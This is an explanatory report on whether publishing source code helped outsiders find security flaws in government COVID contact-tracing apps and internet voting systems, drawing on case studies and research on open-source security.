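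The researchers sent their findings to the developers on 23 May 2020 and later tested the apps again. Some problems had been fixed in four apps, and a fifth app was no longer available. Three apps had new problems, including Catalonia's, which was one of the four with fixes. It no longer had a possible leak of personal data, but it now allowed unencrypted connections and included another tracker.

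Kouliaridis, Kambourakis and colleagues (2020) also worked from binaries in *Dissecting contact tracing apps in the Android platform*. They decompiled 22 European apps, ran them on a tablet and recorded the apps' behaviour. They noticed no covert behaviour, but called this result rudimentary because it depended on which functions they happened to trigger.

Flood and colleagues relied much more on source code. They chose 12 apps that used Apple and Google's framework, all of them open source except Scotland's, which was partly open. Many developers obfuscate their apps, scrambling the names in the code to make decompiled versions harder to read, so the researchers rebuilt some apps from source without obfuscation. They read the code, ran the apps, scanned them with MobSF and then applied their own tool, MonSTER, which checks whether an app calls the framework's functions in a sensible order.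 For example, one rule was that an app should retrieve a user's keys only to send them to a server.

All the apps they could test followed that rule. The more worrying problems concerned what users saw. Latvia's and Austria's apps could show tracing as on after users had turned it off in the phone's settings. Four apps, including Corona-Warn-App, could also show tracing as active when Android had blocked it because a required service, such as Bluetooth, was off. The German app displayed a warning, but the warning was unreliable and users could dismiss it.

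Croatia's app shows why a general scan is not enough. It had the best MobSF score of the 12, 90 out of 100, but failed two of the five MonSTER checks. One of those failures may have been harmless, because the app registered for exposure alerts, though not in the way Google recommended.

### The commissioned reviews

The Linux Foundation paid for a review of COVID Green and COVID Shield, two apps that other governments could adapt. COVID Green was the basis for the apps used in Ireland and several American states, and COVID Shield for Canada's. OSTIF, an organisation that arranges security reviews of open-source software, helped choose the reviewer, Nadim Kobeissi of Symbolic Software. Kobeissi reviewed only the code that ran on phones, because the developers were about to revise the server code heavily.

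The review made seven findings, and the developers fixed three. The first could have let a COVID Green server flood phones with false keys. The second could have caused false warnings, and the third was a fault in COVID Shield's tests, which used empty keys instead of random ones. The fixes for the first two depended on new server checks, which the review did not cover. OSTIF relied on the developers' confirmation that the checks were in place.

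The developers left two privacy problems unfixed. Ireland's app sent positive results by text message through an outside company, which could see who had tested positive. The developers replied that the Irish health authority and data protection regulator had approved this. Canada's app told users that it had "no way of knowing your location, name, or address", although every connection revealed the phone's IP address to the server. The developers said that the Canadian server discarded these addresses, but users could not verify this.

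The studies and reviews therefore differed in how much they depended on published code:

| Work | What they used | Could they have worked without source code? |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | Decompiled binaries | Yes, and they did |
| Kouliaridis and colleagues | Decompiled and running apps | Yes, and they did |
| Flood and colleagues | Source code, and binaries partly rebuilt from it | Only in part, because of obfuscation |
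| OSTIF review | Source code of the phone apps | Only in part |
| GitHub Security Lab | Source code of the German server | Probably not without attacking the live server |

### Whether open apps were safer

None of this evidence shows whether open-source apps had fewer flaws than closed-source ones. Sun and colleagues did not separate their 40 apps into open and closed. Flood and colleagues left out closed apps because all those they found were obfuscated, and OSTIF's review covered only open projects.

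The closest evidence to a comparison is about documentation. Sun and colleagues could not find enough information to assess the privacy of 13 of their 40 apps, and these 13 also had more security and privacy risks than average. But publishing documents is different from publishing code, and the documents may not have made the other apps safer. A careful team with enough time might both write better documents and make fewer mistakes.

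Comparing the open and closed apps among the 40 would not show whether outside review makes apps safer either. In apps built on Apple and Google's framework, the phone does the hardest work, so developers have less to get wrong. If these apps were also more likely to be open, open apps would look safer for a reason unrelated to outside review.

### India's Aarogya Setu

India published the code of its app, Aarogya Setu, under pressure. The app launched on 2 April 2020, and its terms of use banned reverse engineering until shortly before the code release, according to MediaNama. On 26 May, when the app had more than 114 million users, the government released the Android code. It promised the iPhone code within two weeks and the server code later, Business Today's *Aarogya Setu is now open source* reported.

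India's government also announced a bug bounty worth 100,000 rupees, according to its publication Informatics. The Quint reported that the bounty would run for only 30 days and accept security reports by email. A researcher named Saini complained that people had no way to see whether the team had acknowledged, rejected or fixed what they reported.

The best-known criticism of the app came before the release. In May the security researcher Robert Baptiste said he had been able to set his location to any Indian city and look up infected people within 100 kilometres. The developers replied that the app accepted only five fixed distances, up to 10 kilometres. Baptiste answered that someone could still find an exact location by triangulation, combining results from several points. Sharma (2020) called on the developers to clarify whether this was possible. In a comment below the article, someone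 who claimed to have led the app's data science work said that the system prevented it by adding random errors and limiting the number of requests. Those protections would have been on the server, and the commenter acknowledged that the server code was not yet available, so outsiders could not check the answer by reading the code that India had released.

Sharma reported in July that experts considered the published part of the code very different from the app people were using. If they were right, volunteers were looking for flaws in the wrong program. Build verification could have shown whether the phone app was built from the published code.

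The claim that opening the app's code led to hundreds of repairs seems to have no primary source. It probably comes from a misreading of New America's brief, which mentions "hundreds of security flaws", without a source, directly after its passage on Aarogya Setu. The brief appeared 63 days after the code release, so even 200 repairs would have meant more than three a day. That many might have left some public trace, but the bounty programme had no public list of confirmed reports that anyone could use to check even a much smaller number.

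## Voting systems whose code was closed or only partly published

New South Wales kept the source code of its internet voting system, iVote, private, but outsiders still found serious flaws in it. In 2015 two researchers found one by inspecting the code that the voting website sent to voters' browsers. Another became known in 2019 because Switzerland had published code from the same vendor. Closed and partly closed systems like iVote are the closest thing to a comparison group for the published ones, although the group can include only systems that somebody managed to examine.

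### iVote in 2015

iVote opened on 16 March 2015 for a state election, and about 280,000 people voted through it over the next 12 days. Scytl, whose code Swiss Post later published, had developed it with the state's electoral commission. The commission had run several security studies beforehand, and officials had assured the public that the vote "can't be tampered with".

In *The New South Wales iVote System*, Halderman and Teague (2015) describe a review they conducted uninvited while voting was under way. They were not eligible to vote, so they went no further than the login page of the real site. They read the code that the site sent to every browser, then experimented on the commission's public practice site, which ran substantially the same code.

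The commission's own server was well configured. But the voting page also loaded a script from another company's server, which collected visitor statistics. That server still accepted a weak form of encryption left over from American export restrictions of the 1990s, which made the following attack possible:

1. A voter opens iVote on a café's wifi network, which an attacker controls.
2. The browser requests the statistics script. The attacker intercepts the request and forces the connection to use a weak key that the attacker has already broken.
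3. The attacker sends back a different script, and the browser runs it as part of the voting page.
4. The script changes the vote before the page encrypts it. The commission's server receives a properly encrypted vote for the wrong candidate.

Breaking the key took about seven hours and $100 of rented computing. The server normally changed its key about every hour, but the researchers could keep one in use for 17 to 21 hours by holding a connection open. The attack worked on several popular browsers if their users had not installed a recent fix. Halderman also knew of a second weakness, then still secret, that affected all popular browsers.

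The researchers built the attack and tried it only on their own practice votes. They reported it to Australia's computer emergency response team on the afternoon of Friday 20 March, four days after voting opened, and the commission removed the statistics script around midday on Saturday. By then about 66,000 people had voted, and nobody knows whether anyone had used the flaw. The last seat in the upper house was later decided by 3,177 votes.

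Voters could phone a service that read their vote back to them, but an attacker who controlled the voting page could have displayed a fake phone number. Halderman and Teague also described a subtler attack, which they could not test without interfering with real votes. The attacker gives one voter, Bob, the login details of another, Alice, who has already voted the way Bob probably will. Bob phones the service, hears Alice's vote and assumes it is his, while the attacker registers in Bob's name and casts a different vote.

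The researchers argued that secrecy had prevented them from raising these problems before the election. Their argument is more convincing for the phone service, whose design had no detailed public review, than for the statistics script, which anyone who opened the page could see without the server code. But without that code, the researchers could not say what else was wrong. The official documents described the encryption of votes in two different ways, neither of which matched the code in the browser.

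### The Swiss flaw in an Australian election

According to iTnews' *Crypto defect found in Swiss e-voting system*, the commission overhauled iVote for the 2019 state election but still did not publish the code, a decision that an official review by Roger Wilkins had questioned. Voting opened on 11 March, and the next day Teague and her colleagues publicly disclosed the trapdoor in Swiss Post's system. The trapdoor let a dishonest mix server replace votes and still produce a valid proof.

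Scytl checked iVote and found the same flaw. In *Scytl response to questions on notice*, Campbell (2020) told a parliamentary committee that the company delivered a patch on 15 March, eight days before election day. According to SBS's *Serious flaw hits NSW voting system*, the commission argued that the risk was low because the machine that mixed the votes was not connected to any other computer, so an attacker would have needed physical access, the right credentials and altered software. The machine also ran only after voting closed, so the commission, unlike in 2015, had time to fix the flaw before any votes reached the machine.

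Less than two weeks earlier, on 1 March, the accounting firm PwC had submitted its first audit report on iVote. State law required an independent audit before and after the election, and the commission had hired PwC to check 133 controls. PwC identified some real problems, including a tool for managing the vote-checking system that was open to the internet, which the commission fixed. But PwC's *Post-Election Report* (2019) lists source code review as outside its scope, so the audit could not have found the trapdoor.

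### The nearest thing to a natural experiment

One vendor had put the same flaw into two voting systems. Swiss law required the code of one to be published, while New South Wales kept the code of the other, iVote, closed. This created a natural experiment, a comparison that arose without researchers arranging it. Outsiders found the flaw in the Swiss code within five weeks, and nobody had reported it in iVote before then. Haines and colleagues conclude that without the Swiss rules, the flaw would probably have gone unnoticed throughout the Australian election.

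This is the best comparison available, but it has weaknesses. The flawed component was new to iVote, so the flaw had not gone unnoticed in the closed code for years. Campbell explains that the 2015 system shuffled votes in a simpler way and that the mix-net with its mathematical proofs arrived in the 2019 version. The Swiss system also had a public intrusion test with large rewards, which may have attracted experts who would not have come for the code alone. Once the Swiss finding was public, New South Wales knew about it too, so nobody can tell how long the flaw would otherwise have lasted in iVote.

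With the second Swiss flaw, the incomplete hash, outsiders this time knew what to look for but could not check whether iVote had it. On 24 March, the day after the election, the commission announced that the flaw was not relevant to iVote. Campbell said the two systems had architectural differences "that the researchers were unaware of", but the researchers had no access to iVote's code.

The code came out in July, four months after the election. In *Source code for 2019 NSW state election online voting released*, Scytl repeated that the other Swiss findings did not apply to iVote. Teague (2019), in *Faking an iVote decryption proof*, showed that one of them did, because a slightly modified version of the Swiss attack on the decryption proofs would work against iVote too. Teague worked from the protocol description and had not yet looked at the code. She reported the flaw at the end of September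 and published it 45 days later, as the access agreement required.

The commission's mistaken assessment had by then stood for almost eight months. The commission replied that an attacker would have needed physical access to the decryption machine, and Scytl said that nobody could exploit the flaw on a large scale or without detection. Teague answered that the commission apparently ran both the mixing and the decryption on Scytl's software, so the same insider might control both. The commission still accepted the repair and was installing an improved proof in November, according to Computerworld's *Flaw in NSW’s iVote platform confirmed by researcher* (2019). People had cast more than 234,000 votes with the old proof, according to iTnews' *NSW iVote system may have been vulnerable to voter fraud at election* (2019).

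By March 2020, Scytl had received 74 applications for access to the code and had turned down two, both from people it could not contact. It had received only one report, from Teague.

iVote stayed in use despite both flaws until the December 2021 local elections. In those elections, 652,983 people used it, almost three times as many as the NSW Electoral Commission had expected, and many never received their login details. A court voided three council elections, according to iTnews' *Court orders re-vote in three NSW councils after iVote glitch*, and the commission did not use iVote in the 2023 state election. In *Technology assisted voting* (2023), the commission proposes internet voting from 2027 only for people who are blind or have low vision, and only if a secure system is available.

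### Reconstructing the French system from the browser

In June 2022, French citizens abroad cast more than 524,000 votes online over two rounds of the legislative election. The vendor, Voxaly Docaposte, had published only a partial specification. Debant and Hirschi worked out the rest of the protocol in *Reversing, Breaking, and Fixing the French Legislative Election E-Voting Protocol* (2023). Debant was also one of the Nancy researchers who found the secrecy flaw in Swiss Post's new system.

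A few of the researchers' colleagues who were eligible to vote agreed to record everything their browsers exchanged with the voting server. The recordings contained four program files specific to the election, with 15,574 lines of code once the researchers had made them readable. The vendor had scrambled much of this code, so the researchers compared it with an earlier, easier-to-follow version from a large test in 2021. They never sent altered messages to the server, so they could not observe how it handled bad ones, but they inferred some of its checks from error messages hidden in the web pages. The ministry in charge, the vendor and France's cybersecurity agency later confirmed that the reconstruction was correct.

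The first of the two vulnerabilities concerned the receipt. A voter's browser calculated a reference number from the encrypted ballot, and the server sent back four copies of that number. The browser checked two of them. It did not check the two that the voter could see, one on the final page and one in a downloadable receipt. Someone who controlled the connection could exploit this:

1. Alice votes normally and receives a genuine receipt.
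2. Bob votes, and the attacker replaces his ballot with another one.
3. The attacker sends Bob's browser the right number in the two places it checks, and Alice's number in the two places Bob can see.
4. Bob enters his receipt on an independent verification site. The site finds Alice's ballot, and Bob believes that his own vote is in the ballot box.

The attacker could be someone who had broken into the voting server, or an employer that decrypted and inspected its staff's internet traffic. The verification site would have worked as intended. The ministry had commissioned the site from researchers at Debant and Hirschi's laboratory, who could not discuss the system with them because of an embargo.

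The other vulnerability was that nothing tied an encrypted ballot to a particular consulate, although France publishes results for each one. Minsk received six electronic votes in the second round. Suppose an attacker swaps Alice's ballot into the Minsk box and replaces the other five with three votes for the first candidate and two for the second. If the published Minsk result is three votes each, Alice voted for the second candidate. The two vulnerabilities allowed five attack variants, two that tampered with votes and three that exposed them.

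The researchers reported their findings right after the election and waited at least three months before publishing. By June 2023, when some constituencies voted again, the vendor had tied each ballot to its consulate, but it had fixed the receipt less well. The page now showed the number the browser had calculated, but the instructions on the page were to compare it with a copy the browser had already checked. A very careful voter could detect the attack, but only by ignoring those instructions and comparing the number with the one in the downloaded receipt.

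The French system was based on Belenios, an academic design with a security proof, and Belenios has neither vulnerability. Both came from changes made to meet practical needs, such as separate results for each consulate. Debant and Hirschi think the lack of a clear public specification partly explains why nobody noticed the vulnerabilities sooner.

### Voatz, before and after access to the source

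In 2018, West Virginia let some overseas voters vote with a phone app made by Voatz, an American company. In February 2020, Michael Specter, James Koppel and Daniel Weitzner of MIT published an analysis based on decompiling the Android app. They had no server code and did not want to test on a live election system, so they wrote an imitation of the server and connected the app to it. They found that someone who controlled a voter's phone could change the vote, and that someone who only watched the network might be able to work out how a person had voted.

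Testing the real server could have been legally dangerous. West Virginia had already referred one attempted intrusion into the system to the FBI, and press reports linked it to a university student. The MIT team disclosed its findings through the federal cybersecurity agency instead of going to the company first.

Voatz dismissed the MIT findings because the researchers had used an old version of the app and had guessed how the server behaved. The objection was reasonable in principle, since an imitation server could differ from the real one in ways that matter. But Voatz and one of its backers had commissioned a review from the security company Trail of Bits, which had the source code of both the app and the server. The review, published in March 2020, confirmed the MIT findings and listed 79 of its own, about a third of them high severity. Most of the technical problems were still unfixed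 when it was published. West Virginia chose a different system for its 2020 primary.

Voatz is a useful case because two teams examined much the same product with different access. The team without source code showed that the app was unsafe, but Voatz could dispute the result. The team with source code could settle the dispute and also examine the server. But Voatz had hired this team, which would not have published anything without the company's consent, so the review worked partly because Voatz had agreed to make it public.

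### The leaked Diebold code

Diebold made touchscreen voting machines for American polling stations, and its software had passed certification. In January 2003 the activist Bev Harris found the company's files, including source code, on an unprotected website. Six months later Tadayoshi Kohno, Adam Stubblefield, Aviel Rubin and Dan Wallach published an analysis of the code. They showed that voters could make their own smart cards and use them to vote repeatedly. The programmers had also written a single encryption key into the source code, so anyone who learned it could read or alter the data it protected on any machine using that code.

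Diebold replied that the code was out of date and that the researchers had ignored the safeguards at polling stations. Maryland, which was buying the machines, commissioned its own review, which found a high risk of compromise. The state kept the machines but added safeguards. In 2006 a team at Princeton obtained a Diebold machine and demonstrated software that stole votes and could spread between machines on memory cards.

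Douglas Jones, a computer scientist who examined voting machines for the state of Iowa, said he had pointed out the same encryption key mistake to the product's earlier owner in 1997. If so, the flaw remained in the product for about six years after a private reviewer found it and before the public learned of it, which complicates the case for secret review.

Working from leaked files also carried legal risks. Diebold sent copyright complaints to internet providers after students posted its internal emails, and in 2004 a federal court ruled that the company had knowingly misrepresented its rights over some of the emails. The researchers who analysed the code could not have known that a court would rule this way.

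### Moscow's partly published code

Moscow offered internet voting in three of its 45 districts for the city parliament election of 8 September 2019. On 17 July, the city published some of the code and challenged the public to decrypt test votes within 12 hours, the length of the real election. It offered rewards of up to two million roubles, about $30,000. The invitation made researchers' legal position clearer than it was with Voatz, but they had no proper specification, and most of the information was in Russian.

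In August, Pierrick Gaudry, another of the Nancy researchers, recovered the secret keys. Gaudry and Golovnev (2019), in *Breaking the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System*, explain that the keys had fewer than 256 bits, a size researchers had first broken in the mid-1990s. The designers had encrypted each vote in three layers, perhaps hoping to make up for the short keys. But an attacker could break each key separately, so the extra layers only added to the time needed. Using free software on an ordinary desktop computer, Gaudry recovered the three keys in 425, 507 and 314 seconds, or about 21 minutes in all.

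The keys may have been short because the largest ordinary number in the programming language used for the system's blockchain, a shared record of the votes, has 256 bits. The developers switched to a single layer of encryption with a 1,024-bit key. Alexander Golovnev then showed in *An Attack on the Encryption Scheme of the Moscow Internet Voting System* (2019) that the new version still leaked part of each vote.

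The leak depended on which numbers are squares modulo a prime p, meaning that they are the remainder when some whole number's square is divided by p. If p is 23, for example, 3 is a square because 7 × 7 = 49 leaves a remainder of 3, but 5 is not, because no whole number's square leaves 5. As in Swiss Post's system, one part of each encrypted vote was b = m · P^r mod p, where m stood for the candidate and r was random. In the new version, the public key P was a square, so P^r was too. Multiplying by a square doesn't change whether a number is a square, so b was a square exactly when m was.

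Suppose Anna's number is 3, Bruno's is 5, and P^r is 8. A vote for Anna becomes 24, which leaves 1 when divided by 23, a square. A vote for Bruno becomes 40, which leaves 17, a non-square. Anyone can run this test on an encrypted vote without the secret key. In a close race between two candidates, one with a square number and one with a non-square, the test would reveal most people's choices and a running tally.

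The designers at first denied that this was a threat. But the program they sent to volunteers for another public trial on 28 August already contained a fix that was missing from the published code. They published the fix on 6 September, two days before the vote. It squared each candidate's number before encrypting it, so that every vote passed the test and the result revealed nothing.

Publishing Moscow's code more than seven weeks before voting began probably made a difference, because it gave friendly researchers time to break the encryption before anyone else could. Even without the code, anyone could have worked out the secret keys within minutes of the public keys being released, which had to happen when voting began. But the rushed repairs left little time to examine the rest of the system, and Gaudry and Golovnev expected a full specification to reveal further attacks.

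The organisers also cut off access to the blockchain a few hours after releasing the decryption key, so voters could no longer check their ballots there. Journalists at Meduza had saved the data and decrypted 9,810 votes. In one of the three districts, fewer than 100 votes separated the top two candidates.

### Estonia's unpublished voting application

Estonia published the server code of its internet voting system in 2013, but not the application that voters install on their computers. Officials worried that publishing it would help criminals build convincing fakes. Halderman and several colleagues observed the local elections that October, used the published code to build a copy of the system in a laboratory, and reverse-engineered the application. In 2014 they reported that malicious software on a voter's computer or on the vote-counting server could change votes.

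The authorities considered the attacks impractical and kept using the system. Withholding the application apparently slowed the researchers but did not stop them, and the published server code let them test attacks without involving a real election.

### The systems that nobody examined

| System | What outsiders worked from | When they reported or published | What happened to the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
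| iVote, 2015 | Browser code and a practice site | Four days after voting opened | Fixed within a day |
| iVote, trapdoor | Published Swiss code | The day after voting opened | Patch delivered three days later |
| iVote, decryption proof | Protocol description | Six months after the election | Fix under way in November 2019 |
| France | Browser code and a partial specification | Right after the election | Partly fixed by June 2023 |
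| Voatz | Decompiled app | More than a year after its first use in West Virginia | Mostly unfixed a month later |
| Diebold | Leaked source code | Six months after the leak | Safeguards added, but machines still open to attack in 2006 |
| Moscow | Partial source code | In the weeks before the election | Both flaws fixed before the vote |
| Estonia | Server code, decompiled application and observation | Seven months after the observed election | Authorities disputed the risk |

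Every system in the table had serious flaws, but this does not mean that closed voting systems generally do, because researchers tend to choose systems they already suspect and need some form of access, such as a web page, an app or a leak. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 authorities use closed systems, and outsiders examine five and find flaws in all of them. The public record would be the same whether the other 45 had equally serious flaws or none.

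Scytl also claimed to sell internet voting systems in Canada, Brazil, Mexico, India and the United Kingdom, among other countries. Haines and colleagues could not tell whether the flaws they had found affected any of these systems, because many of Scytl's customers did not publish their code.

The published record is also a poor guide to how often outsiders can find flaws without source code. A team has little to publish if it gives up on an app with scrambled code after three months, or if its lawyers advise it not to start. An attacker who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it secret.

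## What decided whether flaws were found

Ten of the cases are similar enough to compare by the most serious flaw that outsiders found in each. Published source code seems to have helped most when the flaw was on the operator's own servers, and the finder's skills seem to have mattered in almost every case.

| Case | Public at the time | Finder and method | Earlier checks that missed the flaw | Response |
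|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss Post, 2019 | Specification and source code | Three sets of cryptographers, from the published documents and code | Audit of the mathematical proofs, certification | Fix planned for the next release |
| Swiss Post, new system | Specification and source code | Cortier and colleagues, studying the protocol | Formal proofs | Patch promised before any real vote |
| CHVote, 2025 | Specification and reference code | Cortier and colleagues, studying the protocol | Formal proofs | System not in use |
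| COVIDSafe, 2020 | Nothing yet | Mussared and Tiu, analysing the released app | A week of outside advice, reviews by government agencies | About three weeks |
| Corona-Warn-App, 2020 | All code, including the server's | Muñoz, with an automated query | Possibly the fortnightly official tests | Six days |
| iVote, 2015 | Only what browsers received | Halderman and Teague, from browser code | Several security studies | Less than a day |
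| iVote, 2019 | Nothing, but Swiss code from the same vendor | The finders of the Swiss flaw | An audit that excluded source code | Patch in three days |
| France, 2022 | Partial specification | Debant and Hirschi, by reverse engineering | Not known | Partly fixed a year later |
| Voatz, 2020 | Nothing | Three MIT researchers, by decompiling the app | Not known | Mostly unfixed a month later |
| Moscow, 2019 | Part of the source code | Gaudry, from the code | Not known | Within weeks |

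### Flaws on servers and flaws on phones

In COVIDSafe, Voatz, the French system and the 2015 version of iVote, the flaw affected software that ran on people's own phones or computers, and outsiders found it without published source code. In both Swiss Post systems, CHVote, Corona-Warn-App and the 2019 version of iVote, the flaw was in the operator's servers or in how they worked together. Finding each of these flaws depended on published code or specifications, although for iVote the published material was another country's.

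This is probably because researchers can reverse-engineer a program that reaches users, but not one that stays with the operator. A government that publishes its app's source code but withholds its server code, as Australia did, has released the code that outsiders needed least.

Moscow is a mixed case, because publishing the code mainly brought the discovery forward.

### The same few specialists

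Vanessa Teague or researchers from the laboratory in Nancy took part in seven of the ten discoveries. Two of the other finders also had skills that closely matched the flaws they found. Mussared developed Bluetooth products, and Muñoz had already studied the same mistake in a different program.

Swiss Post's bounty payments were similarly concentrated. By 20 January 2022 the new programme had received 122 reports and paid out €79,000, according to SecurityWeek's *Vulnerabilities in Swiss E-Voting System Earn Researchers Big Bounties* (2022). The Nancy team's €40,000 and Ruben Santamarta's €27,000 made up about 85 per cent of that total. Santamarta had spent years finding flaws in industrial, satellite and aviation systems. His highest-paid finding by then, at €15,000, was that a malicious USB stick could overwrite files on a key election computer that staff kept off the network.

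This doesn't prove that crowds are useless. Voting specialists will naturally be among those who find voting flaws, and ordinary users were good at noticing when COVIDSafe interfered with their other devices. But none of the ten flaws produced a symptom that an ordinary user would have recognised.

### Specifications, rewards and the operator's duties

A readable specification seems to have mattered about as much as the code. The serious Swiss flaws of 2019 were visible in the specification, whereas the researchers who studied the French system had to reconstruct one before they could analyze it. The specification and the code are most useful together. Haines and colleagues noticed that Scytl's security report described a decryption proof that appeared to be correct, but the protocol specification and the program used a different, faulty one, so someone who read only the report would have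 approved a method that the system did not use.

Money mattered less. Most of the people who found flaws were academics, who could publish their findings and did not need a bounty to make the work worthwhile. The 2019 intrusion test offered large rewards, but its participants found none of the critical flaws. Money may be more useful for keeping a capable person working on the code, as it perhaps was during the two years Santamarta spent on the Swiss system.

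The effect of restrictions on publishing is harder to measure, because nobody records the researchers who decided not to start. For example, the release of iVote's code drew dozens of applicants but almost no reports. The access terms may have put applicants off, or the applicants may have lost interest once the election was over.

An operator's duty to respond had more effect on fixing flaws than on finding them. Singapore, for instance, fixed the stored-identifier flaw within a day, while Australia took more than two weeks. The Swiss authorities had more power to get flaws fixed than either country, because a canton could not use a system that failed to meet the ordinance's requirements.

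### How three specialists can outperform 5,000 testers

A simple model shows why the number of reviewers is a poor guide to the chance of finding a flaw. If reviewer i has a probability pᵢ of finding it, and the reviewers succeed or fail independently, the probability that at least one of them finds it is

P = 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ)

The symbol ∏ means multiplying all the terms (1 − pᵢ) together. Each term is one reviewer's chance of missing the flaw, so the product is the chance that every reviewer misses it.

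Suppose 5,000 people take part in an intrusion test and each has a 0.0001 chance of finding a subtle cryptographic flaw. Together they have a chance of 1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.39. Three specialists who each have a 0.5 chance would together have a chance of 1 − 0.5³, or about 0.88. The organisers would need nearly 21,000 ordinary testers to match that. These probabilities are invented, and real ones would be very hard to estimate.

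The formula also overestimates a large group's chance of finding a flaw, because reviewers often miss the same things. Suppose the three specialists trained in the same field, and each has a 0.9 chance of finding a familiar kind of flaw but only a 0.1 chance of finding an unfamiliar one. If the two kinds are equally common, each specialist still finds half of all flaws on average, but together they find 99.9 per cent of the familiar flaws and only 27 per cent of the unfamiliar ones. Their overall chance of finding a flaw is then about 0.64, instead of the 0.88 the formula gives. Seven more specialists with the same training would raise it only to about 0.83, and adding one person with a different background could help more.

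In the extreme case, pᵢ is zero for everyone. If all 5,000 testers attack a voting website from outside and nobody considers a dishonest mix server, they will not find the trapdoor, and doubling their number won't help.

Shared blind spots are common. Haines and colleagues looked at other programs for mixing votes and found that the weakness behind the Swiss trapdoor was fairly widespread, so separate groups of developers had overlooked the same problem. In *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, the security researcher Ross Anderson points out that one person can test a program until it appears very reliable, and a second tester can then quickly find several bugs. Testers tend to concentrate on what interests them or suits their equipment.

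Reviewers who follow the same official checklist can all miss the same flaws. In a 2010 study of electronic health record systems, Ben Smith and colleagues attacked one open-source and one proprietary product, and found that they could expose every user's login details and let any user edit any patient's record. The test scripts used by the leading American certification scheme would have missed these flaws, according to the study's abstract in the Rochester Institute of Technology's *Publications* list.

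### What studies of open-source software found

Open-source software offers far more data than ten government systems. Andrew Meneely and Laurie Williams tested the many-eyes claim on the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system that inspired the claim. They reported in 2009 that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times more likely to have a known vulnerability than other files.

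Meneely's updated figures in *Investigating the Relationship between Developer Collaboration and Software Security* show that 44.4 per cent of kernel files with at least nine developers had a known vulnerability, compared with about 3 per cent of all files in the study. However, files with that many developers made up only 9.5 per cent of the vulnerable files. In the kernel, the PHP programming language and the Wireshark network tool, files with six or more developers were at least four times as likely to be vulnerable as the rest.

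This is weaker evidence against Raymond than it looks. Meneely and Williams counted people who changed a file, and every change can introduce a mistake. Important or complicated files probably attract both more developers and more people looking for flaws, and the study could include only flaws that somebody had found. We can also learn little from the result about published government code, which most outsiders can read but not change.

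A 2014 study of Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, comes closer because it counted reviewers. Meneely and colleagues examined 159,254 code reviews and 667 vulnerabilities that the reviews had missed. Files with more reviewers were more likely to be vulnerable, even after the team allowed for file size, perhaps because project leaders assign more reviewers to risky code. Files were less likely to be vulnerable if their reviewers had previously helped review fixes for security flaws, which fits the voting and tracing cases well.

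Another Chromium study in RIT's list compared security flaws with ordinary bugs. The files with the most bugs for their size were not the ones with the most vulnerabilities. This supports the suspicion that Raymond's argument does not carry over to security.

In *Milk or Wine*, Ozment and Schechter examined whether public code becomes safer with age. They traced 140 vulnerabilities reported over seven and a half years in OpenBSD, an open-source operating system whose developers prioritize security. Of these, 87 had been in the code since the start of the study. Half of those took more than two and a half years to be reported, even though the developers had carried out an extensive security audit shortly before the study began.

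Reports of these old flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. People had found about two-thirds of the flaws by the end, according to one statistical model. But fewer reports could also mean that fewer people were looking, and Ozment and Schechter had no data on how many people searched or how skilled they were.

Their result challenged *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, in which Rescorla could not rule out that people find flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years. If they did, each repair would make little difference to the number left for attackers. *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, a later study by Shi, Zou and colleagues, followed OpenBSD for 22 years and also found that it had become more secure, though its newer developers did not necessarily write safer code. Security therefore seems to improve, but slowly.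 In *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, Schneier cites GitHub research that found vulnerabilities went undetected for four years on average.

A voting system has to be safe on election day, so a review process that takes years is of limited use unless someone speeds it up.

### Heartbleed and the xz backdoor

Whether a flaw is found depends greatly on who happens to be looking, as Heartbleed shows. Heartbleed was a flaw in OpenSSL, a program that much of the web used to encrypt its connections. A user could send a server a short message labelled as longer than it was, and the server would fill the gap in its reply with whatever was next in its memory, possibly including passwords or encryption keys. The cause was a missing length check, which many programmers could have recognised. Yet the flaw was in the public code of a released version for two years before two separate teams found it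 in 2014.

The aftermath is a rough before-and-after test. *The Impact of a Major Security Event on an Open Source Project* (2020) reports that by the end of 2016, monthly changes to OpenSSL's code had tripled and people had found and fixed 91 vulnerabilities. The code had been public all along, but people were now putting more work into it, so the small number of known flaws before 2014 had been a sign of neglect.

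Someone using the name Jia Tan contributed for about two years to xz, a compression tool in most Linux systems, and became one of its maintainers. In February 2024 Jia Tan deliberately released a version with a backdoor, a hidden way into servers that used it. About five weeks later Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, noticed that remote logins on a test system were taking half a second longer than usual. Freund traced the delay to xz and reported the backdoor before most of the widely used stable versions of Linux had adopted the new release.

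Open development gave the attacker a way to join the project, but it also let Freund investigate without a vendor's permission. Reading the code in the public repository would not have been enough, because the instructions that activated the backdoor were only in the packaged release. Comparing that package with the repository, much as in build verification, might have exposed the backdoor sooner. The discovery was also lucky, since a backdoor that caused no delay could have spread much further.

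### Whether openness helps attackers just as much

Publishing code also helps people who want to exploit it. Anderson argues that under ideal conditions the two effects cancel out. In his model, testers find the easiest flaws first and developers fix each one immediately. After t hours of testing, the rate at which someone who keeps searching will find another flaw is roughly

K / t

where K depends on the initial quality of the code. Twice as much testing halves the rate.

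Now suppose that hiding the source code makes flaws λ times harder to find. An attacker's hour is then worth only 1/λ of an hour with the code. But if the testers also lacked the code, their t hours were worth only t/λ and they left more flaws behind. The attacker's rate of success is

(1/λ) × K / (t/λ) = K / t

which is the same as before. Anderson cites an estimate that λ is between 3 and 5 for mature software. Take λ = 4 and K = 1. After 10,000 hours of testing with open code, an attacker needs about 10,000 hours to find a flaw. If the code is closed, the same testing is worth 2,500 hours, so the next flaw would take 2,500 hours to find with the source code. Without it, the attacker needs four times as long, which is again 10,000.

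Anderson showed that the choice between open and closed code makes no difference to security if a system has many independent flaws, people find them at random, developers repair them at once, and secrecy hinders attackers and defenders equally. Real systems break these conditions in several ways, so Anderson did not conclude that the choice is unimportant in practice.

Secrecy helps most when a vendor's own staff test thoroughly with the source code and attackers have to work without it. The attacker's rate then falls to K/(λt), which in the example is a quarter of the open rate. Anderson expects this advantage to fade in mass-market software, where outside testers soon put in far more hours than the vendor. Voting systems have few outside testers, so the advantage could last longer.

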